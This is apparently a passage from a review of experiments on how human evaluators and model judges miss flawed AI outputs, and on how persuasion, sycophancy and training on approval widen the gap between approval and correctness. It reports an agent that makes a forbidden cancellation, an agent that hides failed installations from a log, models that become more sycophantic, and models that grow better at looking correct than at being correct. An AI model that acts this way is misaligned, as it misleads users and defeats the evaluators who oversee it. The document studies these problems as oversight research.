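*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested more specialised evaluators on a task with less clear-cut answers. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored them on ten such qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

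The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They analyzed 26 planted errors and counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. By that standard, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the AI's correct scores. The experts gave some of the other 56% a neutral rating of 3, so they didn't endorse every error they failed to catch.

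Bigger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Their own blind scores differed from the reference score by 0.87 points on average, and they agreed with one another only moderately. A two-point error on a quality like pacing can easily pass for a difference of taste, but taste is a harder excuse for the 45% of four-point errors they missed, because an error that large moves the score from one end of the scale to the other.

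The planted errors had little effect on the experts' own scores. The experts revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. An unrevised score shows that the expert kept the earlier blind score, but not that the expert approved the error. Of the revisions that followed a planted error, 17% moved toward the error. These revisions made up about 4% of all scores exposed to a planted error.

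In their agreement ratings, people approved most of the AI's errors, even though their own scores were largely free of them. Scoring the videos before seeing the AI's scores probably helped, although the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first. But this method requires evaluators to do the whole task before checking anyone else's work, so checking no longer saves the effort that makes it attractive.

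### Code that passes its tests

Ground truth can be established more firmly for programs than for teaching videos. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's first version was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed the checks that came with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed those checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input.

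The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read, edit and run the code, and they moved on when it passed the checks and they were satisfied with it. They could also question the agent that had delivered the defective code, but they had no other AI help.

Participants handed over 43 of 71 programs (61%) with the silent defect still in them. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The 61% includes any defect that a participant noticed but failed to fix. The experiment has no matching false rejection rate, because a participant who doubted a correct program could test it further and then hand it over.

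Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced, so the exact figures are uncertain. Participants' self-reported experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share they resolved.

The differences between tasks were larger still. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in a task about adding up a member's charges and refunds, but only 8% in a task called Conflicts. Both tasks asked for a single Python function and had criteria that a test could settle. The fact that a task is short, technical and has clear criteria is therefore a poor guide to how many of its defects a reviewer will catch.

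Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those who found a defect also had to fix it, which took time, so the difference doesn't by itself show that giving evaluators more time would help them catch more defects. In the web-agent study, where people only gave a verdict, those who caught errors took hardly any longer than those who missed them.

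The experiment's two rounds give better evidence that people can improve. In the first round of three tasks, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects. They then saw how their programs had performed, and in the second round they resolved 51%. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the result still supports the optimists' expectation that evaluators who learn about their mistakes will check better.

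A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the finding needs to be replicated. The pattern fits what regular AI users told the same researchers in interviews. One had stopped examining an AI's work once it seemed to be doing a good job, and another had started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

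People also approve wrong outputs at high rates when they judge less than a whole program. An assertion is a statement in a program about what must be true at that point, such as that a total is never negative. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. That implies a false rejection rate of 26% and a false approval rate of 51%. If half the assertions in a batch were wrong, about 41% of the ones these programmers approved would be wrong.

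Security flaws are a harder case because a program can do everything its user asked and still be unsafe. Most of the human studies that *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reviews looked at people writing code with AI rather than checking it. In one that came close to a planted-error test, Serafini and colleagues gave 76 participants a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure way of scrambling data. Warnings didn't overcome the participants' reliance on the chatbot.

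*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on security flaws that nobody had planted. In 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the AI's code accepted any user ID sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further concerns, and it raised some. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. The sessions suggest that many flaws get through because nobody looks for them, though they don't provide a false approval rate.

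### What the rates can and can't settle

| Study | Evaluators | Flawed outputs let through | Correct outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, web answers, both interfaces | 12 technology employees | 46% | 4% |
| *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* | 86 Python programmers | 51% | 26% |
| Dong and colleagues, scores for videos | 12 people with teaching experience | 56% | 10% |
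| Dissanayake and colleagues, short programs | 36 people with Python skills | 61% | Not applicable |

The rates in this table depend on which flaws the experimenters chose, so we can't conclude from them that people miss about half of all flaws. Experimenters have little reason to choose flaws that everybody or nobody would catch. If Dissanayake and colleagues had also counted the programs that visibly failed, their overall rate would have been lower, since participants readily noticed those failures.

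For the same reason, we can't tell from the table whether the false approval rate grows with the length of the work. People did about as badly on single assertions as on long web traces, but the evaluators and the flaws also differed. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, and they show that the rate falls with expertise and with the size of the error, and varies greatly between tasks of similar length. A direct test of the pessimists' claim would have the same evaluators judge short and long versions of the same work with comparable flaws.

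Planted errors may also differ from the ones AI systems make on their own. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that an expert could have recognised only with knowledge from outside the video. One of their videos already contained such an error, which placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, though one commented on lacking the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the error. The experts' 44% catch rate probably overstates how often they would catch errors of this kind.

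Planting errors can also bias the result the other way. The silent defects in the programming study had to pass the supplied checks, while many natural bugs make a program crash. The wrong answers in the web-agent study came from real runs of the agent, and participants still approved 46% of them, but the researchers favoured tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot.

Half of the answers in that study were wrong, which is far more than a user of a good system would meet. People approved 46% of the wrong answers and 96% of the correct ones, so about 32% of the approved answers were wrong. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the same approval rates would have reduced that share to about 2.5%. The interviews suggest that people check less after a run of successes, so they might approve a larger share of the wrong answers when a system is more reliable. But even if they approved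 90% of them, only about 5% of the approved answers would be wrong, so a careless evaluator can look good when the system is mostly reliable.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also chose the time limit, setting it at five minutes so that every session would fit into an hour. Outside the experiment, people might spend anywhere from ten seconds to an afternoon on an answer, depending on how many answers they have to review and how much they rely on each one.

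Participants' motivation matters for the same reason. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes an experiment that primed people to distrust the AI and gave them an incentive to do so, to test their ability to judge its work rather than their willingness to try. Most of the rates above reflect both ability and willingness. The distinction matters for the dispute because better pay and feedback can make people look harder but can't give them knowledge they lack.

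### When a model does the checking

Developers often replace human evaluators with language models, which can read far more than people. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared one such model with human evaluators on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In each task, an AI agent talks to a customer and can change a database, within the rules of an airline or a shop. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, read the transcript of each episode and passed or failed it. Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 episodes without seeing the model's verdicts.

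The judge and the people agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 58.4% of episodes, after weighting the sample to represent the full set. The judge passed episodes that the people had failed in 39.9% of cases, and failed ones that they had passed in 1.8%. Im describes the 39.9% as a share of the episodes that the people failed, but the three figures must be shares of all episodes because they add up to 100%, allowing for rounding. The people failed about 43% of the episodes, so the judge's false approval rate is about 92% and its false rejection rate is about 3%. The approval gap is 38 points.

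In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that couldn't be cancelled under the airline's rules. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. The sample contained 11 forbidden changes of this kind, and the judge passed all of them, even when it was given the rules. Running the judge twice on the same episode gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so the error is systematic. A simple check caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. Someone has to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the check doesn't show whether a permitted change was the right one.

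A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better, with a false approval rate of about 30% and a false rejection rate of about 23%. Its approval gap was almost zero, although about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Giving it the rules, as Im did next, mainly made it stricter. It then rejected all 11, but also 40 of the 55 episodes that the people had judged correct in every respect.

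The human labels aren't perfect either. The two labellers, Im and a colleague at the same organisation, initially agreed on this question in 84% of the episodes. Some of the stronger judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be the labellers' errors, but their disagreement is far too small to explain a false approval rate of 92%.

Experiments with models can also keep the evaluator and the questions fixed while changing the source of the errors, which is hard to do with people. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge one another's answers. To compare error detection fairly, they kept only questions that every model had got wrong at least once, and used one wrong answer per model for each question.

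Errors by stronger models were harder to detect. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model acting as judge, approved 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. The researchers' case studies suggest that this happened because weak models contradicted themselves, which the judge could notice, while strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it.

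Harder questions made the judges reject more correct answers, but had no consistent effect on how many errors they caught. The judges often seemed to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on a hard question they would reject a correct answer because their own was wrong. These findings count against the simple version of the pessimists' claim, that difficulty itself makes flaws harder to see, but support another version, that flaws become harder to see because the system producing them has improved.

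More capable models were generally better judges, but GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at judging answers from strong models. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer judges may do better, though they will also have to judge answers from newer models.

A stronger producer makes fewer mistakes, which can outweigh the judge's lower rate of detecting them. If a weak model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong, then at the false approval rates above, the judge would approve about 19 wrong answers from the weak model and 8 from the strong one. The strong model is better for users, but its remaining mistakes are harder for a developer to train away, because the judge rewards five out of every six of them.

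It is less clear whether people show the same pattern. The web-agent studies used GPT-4o in the second experiment and GPT-5 in the third, but the tasks and displays also changed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the stronger model.

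## Experiments on persuasive outputs

Unlike a bug in a program, an argument can affect an evaluator's ability to find its flaws, because it changes the beliefs the evaluator uses to judge it. Suppose an AI system submits a broken program twice, the second time with a page confidently arguing that it handles every case. The program is no better, but more reviewers may approve it the second time, and each extra approval widens the approval gap.

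Most persuasion experiments measure changes of opinion, which are weaker evidence than approval of errors because someone who comes to support a policy after talking to a chatbot may well be right. Participants also aren't asked to find mistakes, whereas paid evaluators are, and evaluators can often look things up.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade others for sport or for a living, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI system or a person, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted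 with an AI about a non-political topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
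| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points. All the human groups except the online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their row comes from a comparison within the second experiment. On the same basis, they had trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching, but the increase in how far they themselves moved opinions was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

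The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Developers could make a system less persuasive by limiting how much it writes to the evaluator, although the limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

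Participants also rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and their ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), but nobody had asked them to look for inaccurate claims. The researchers identified the inaccurate claims with an automated fact-checker that searched the web, and an evaluator could use one too.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This shows that the effect extends to what people do with small amounts of money, but because giving to charity isn't an error, it doesn't show that the AI led people to make mistakes.

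When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for training than for politics, because a rater who judges an output right after reading it does so before the effect has faded.

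### Accuracy as persuasiveness rises

The group's earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

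The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using an AI with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The instruction to supply facts, for example, lowered it from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Other changes had these effects:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims accurate (points) |
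| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: a reward model picks each reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: training on successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B: instruction to use fabricated information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that falsehood itself didn't persuade people. A simpler explanation is that people responded to the number of claims, and models made more mistakes when they included more claims. Accuracy can then fall even though nobody is selecting for false claims.

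The reward model is the closest parallel to RLHF. It was trained on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, and it picked the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. It reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much further with the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, for which Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Participants didn't judge claims individually, so these experiments don't give a false approval rate.

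### Wrong answers with money at stake

A quiz comes closer to the evaluator's situation because each question has a right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for accuracy. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

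Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a person did. Persuasion accounts for only part of these false approval rates, since people working alone got about 30% of their answers wrong.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
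| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None (working alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

If Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time, quiz takers would average about 69%, slightly worse than if they had never spoken to it. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points.

Optimists can reply that true claims are easier to argue for, and the quiz results partly support this. On balance, Claude's arguments for right answers corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its arguments for wrong answers made wrong about 22% of those that would otherwise have been right. The comparison somewhat favors the arguments for right answers, because many people with a wrong answer were probably guessing, and a guess is easy to change.

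Another reply is that developers can warn evaluators. Liu and colleagues told every quiz taker who had a persuader that its input might not be helpful, so the experiment can't measure the warning's effect. Experience did help. With each question, quiz takers became about 1.6 points less likely to follow Claude's wrong arguments, but they showed no clear decline in following its right ones. With more questions, they might have learned to tell the two apart fairly well, or Claude might have needed a new approach.

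Because the experiment banned web searches, it didn't test whether access to sources helps. People in the web-agent study could use a browser freely and still approved many wrong answers, so access alone may not be enough.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether AI persuades people more easily of true claims than of false ones. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued either for it or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so participants who came to believe a theory more strongly usually became less accurate. This makes the study more relevant to approval than the political experiments, although participants reported their own beliefs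 and did not check an AI's work.

A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant for either version, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, though it did produce more of the very large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

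In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. But a combined analysis of all four experiments, which left out conversations where the AI didn't argue its assigned side, found higher overall ratings for the AI that argued against the theory.

The researchers then told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting a theory but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. Part of the difference arose because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. This safeguard works on the system that produces the argument, and developers can apply it only if they know how to make the system truthful.

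The 4.6 points that remained are evidence that evaluators need to do more than check facts. Fewer than 6% of the claims this model made in support of the theories were clearly false, but it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. An evaluator who looked up every claim would find little to object to and might still approve a false conclusion.

Showing people the opposing case worked well. After the first experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But participants also learned from this conversation that the AI had misled them, which an evaluator doesn't normally know. Debate between AI models is meant to supply the opposing case when nobody knows in advance which side is right.

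The fourth experiment used newer models and asked participants to write a social media post about the theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they promoted a theory, but none statistically significantly increased the share of participants willing to post in support of it. The posts were only an exercise, but this result may be more encouraging. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public than about what they tell a survey, and an evaluator who has to answer for each verdict might be more careful too.

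### Agreeable answers

An output can also win approval by agreeing with what the evaluator already thinks. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it. Studies of sycophancy often ask people to rate answers, so they measure approval more directly than studies of political persuasion.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people that compared AI replies that took the user's side in a personal conflict with replies that didn't. Two of the experiments used written scenarios in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. In these, people who read the sycophantic reply felt 62% and 43% more in the right, respectively, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When 800 people discussed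 a real conflict of their own, sycophantic replies had smaller effects, making them feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

People nevertheless trusted the sycophantic AI more. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers the first scenario experiment and the live one, participants rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. If we accept the community's verdict as the ground truth, participants in the written scenarios rated worse advice more highly. The live conversations are harder to interpret because nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person, a mild form of warning, didn't weaken its effect on their judgement.

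People also prefer a sycophantic AI when they can compare it with alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants might therefore have picked a different AI if asked which was most useful.

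Naveed and Fain (2026) found a narrower effect in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured its accuracy when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. An "objective" version scored 81.9%, the ordinary model 59.6% and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Separate groups of about 200 people then discussed policy with these versions or used them for feedback on emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary model.

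Training on such ratings would discourage the objective version's behaviour without rewarding the ordinary model for becoming more sycophantic. Harm to users was also hard to detect, since the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. The raters never saw the wrong answers in the accuracy test, so the study doesn't show that they approved of errors.

The harm is clearer when users have something to discover. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a task in which people had to work out a hidden rule, that the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT model. A sycophantic assistant tends to supply examples that fit the user's guess. Someone who suspects that the numbers must rise by two, for instance, might get 8, 10 and 12, which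 fit both the guess and the real rule, so the user can't learn from them that the guess is wrong.

Users may not realise this is happening. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and mostly didn't notice the sycophancy. One got a poor result with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions. As a group, though, they felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so their ratings still contained some information about which one had helped them.

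## What happens when a model is trained on approval

The people in those experiments rated systems that had already been trained. Developers who train a model on such ratings risk teaching it behavior that an evaluator mistakenly favored. That risk depends mainly on whether the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

### Random and systematic errors

The evaluator from the earlier example approves 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and the model it judges gets 70 of every 100 outputs right. The simplest way to train on this evaluator's approval is to have the model imitate the approved outputs. Of every 100 outputs, the evaluator approves 63 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so 12.5% of the outputs the model imitates are wrong.

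The developer could check those 72 outputs again and keep only the ones that pass. If the evaluator's errors are independent across checks, a wrong output has a 30% chance of passing each time. After the second check, about 56.7 correct outputs and 2.7 wrong ones remain on average, so the wrong share falls to about 4.5%. A third check lowers it to 1.6%, but each check also rejects about a tenth of the remaining correct outputs.

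Repeating the check doesn't help if the errors are systematic. Suppose the 9 wrong outputs passed because they share a flaw that this evaluator never notices. They will pass every repeated check, so the share of wrong outputs will stay at 12.5%. Another evaluator helps only if that person notices the flaw.

The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues seem to have made many of the same errors. Each student's verdicts correlated at about 0.49 with whether the program worked, and two students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other. If the students had erred independently, the correlation between their verdicts would have been only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), because only the program's correctness would have linked them.

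Suppose training continues until it can no longer raise approval. With independent errors, correct outputs earn more approval on average than wrong ones, so the model ends up producing only correct outputs, and the evaluator approves 90% of them. With systematic errors, the model can learn to produce only the kinds of output that always pass. If it replaces the 28 rejected outputs with a mix like the 72 approved ones, approval reaches 100% and correctness 87.5%. The approval gap grows from 2 points to 12.5, even though more of the outputs are correct than before.

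| | Correct per 100 | Approved per 100 | Approval gap (points) | False approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70 | 72 | 2 | 30% |
| Independent errors, after training | 100 | 90 | −10 | No wrong outputs left |
| Systematic errors, rejected outputs replaced by a mix like the approved ones | 87.5 | 100 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Systematic errors, rejected outputs all replaced by convincing wrong ones | 63 | 100 | 37 | 100% |

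The false approval rate rises to 100% in both systematic cases because training has removed every flaw the evaluator could see. A rise in that rate after training therefore does not prove that the work got worse.

In this example, 7 of the rejected outputs were correct, so correctness falls only if fewer than 7 of the 28 replacements are correct. This would require the model to find convincing wrong outputs much more easily than convincing right ones, perhaps because the task is too hard for it. The UK AI Security Institute has raised a related worry about optimisation pressure in automated research.

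### How noisy a check can be

The theory of independent errors is now fairly precise. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reinforcement learning with a checker that sometimes passes wrong outputs and fails correct ones. In this model, the outcome depends on a single number, Youden's index:

J = share of correct outputs approved − share of wrong outputs approved

The evaluator in the example has a J of 0.6. Whenever J is positive, wrong outputs eventually die out, and the noise only slows this down. When J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong outputs, and when it is negative, wrong outputs take over.

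*Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the size of the slowdown. A correct output earns an average reward of 0.9 from this evaluator, and a wrong one earns 0.3. Common training methods score each output against the average for a group of outputs on the same task, so the 0.3 that both kinds receive cancels out, leaving a difference of 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect checker.

Almost any evaluator meets this standard. The people who checked a web agent's answers had a J of about 0.50, and the programmers who judged AI-written assertions had a J of 0.23. Even the small judge model in Im's customer-service study, which approved 92% of the failed episodes, had a J of about 0.05.

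But the derivation requires the checker's errors to depend only on whether the output is correct. Im's judge doesn't meet that condition. It passed all 11 forbidden database changes in the sample, so training a model on its verdicts would not discourage such changes.

Limited experiments with random errors fit the theory. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code while varying how often the checker wrongly passed or failed a program. With both error rates at 5%, the model's average unit-test score peaked at 0.892. With 30% false approvals, close to the rate in the running example, it peaked at 0.905 when the checker also failed 5% of correct programs and at 0.893 when it failed 15%. These differences are too small to mean much, since nearly every figure comes from a single run.

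The experiment is also a weak test, because the score still peaked at 0.781 when both error rates were 50%. Verdicts with those error rates are random, so a model can't learn from them what is correct. Most of the score must have come from something other than accurate verdicts, so noise in the verdicts could lower it only a little. Peak scores also wouldn't show any decline later in a run.

Weak test suites are a more realistic source of error. Their errors are systematic, because the same program normally gets the same verdict every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured what happens when models train on such suites. The share of wrong programs that passed drifted down in one of its three sets of training runs and stayed flat in the other two. The theory of independent errors predicts that this share will eventually fall to zero.

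The models didn't learn to exploit the weak tests more and more, which is moderately good news. But close to half of the reward given to programs the tests should have failed went to programs with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could predict from the tasks themselves, and a developer who watched only the overall rate would have missed them.

Some systematic errors, such as sycophancy, do grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links this growth to the preference data that people supply. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises roughly when it happens: training pushes a model toward agreement if, among the answers it already gives, those that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than the rest. A modest preference is enough to push the model toward agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that people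 rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, and a reward model that learned this preference would reward the model for agreeing more often.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator who can't see a relevant fact can also make the same mistake every time, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on approval does in such cases.

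In their main example, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message there, but the agent can add a short instruction that discards such messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure.

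Suppose the evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −10, and thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability p. The silent log is then worth −10p on average, which is better than −5 whenever p is below one half, so an evaluator who isn't suspicious enough rewards the agent for hiding its errors. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of the example, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

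More time with the log wouldn't help this evaluator, and neither would a colleague who reads the same log.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the agent installs a software package that prints no message when the installation succeeds. An evaluator who takes silence as a sign that the agent did nothing will push the agent to print a long, detailed log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss next steps.

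They prove that, under their assumptions, training on approval must cause at least one of these problems whenever the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. The argument is short. Let A be how good the agent's behaviour looks on average and V how good it is. Let O be the evaluator's average overestimate and U the average underestimate. Then

A − V = O − U

Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises A and lowers V, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, so O rises, U falls, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in O that makes the agent look better *deceptive inflation*, and a fall in U that comes at the expense of V *overjustification*. With yes-or-no verdicts, O is the share of outputs wrongly approved, U is the share wrongly rejected, and the left side is the approval gap.

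The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who would judge correctly with a full view, so the harm it describes comes only from the restricted view.

Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into the training process in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. The agent then learned the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction also required knowing exactly what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, which nobody knows about a real person. Showing evaluators more of what happened therefore seems more promising.

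### Training a model and testing it on people

Theory and simulation do not settle what happens with human evaluators. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models on stand-ins for human approval, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was built from people's verdicts on such arguments in an earlier study. The general one was built from the preferences of people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies. In the programming task, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests.

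The evaluators for the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model blindly. They paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell evaluators whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

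| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points and the approval gap widened by about 11 points, according to figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). This result is closer to the bottom row of the selection example than to the benign case, where the work improves as the gap grows.

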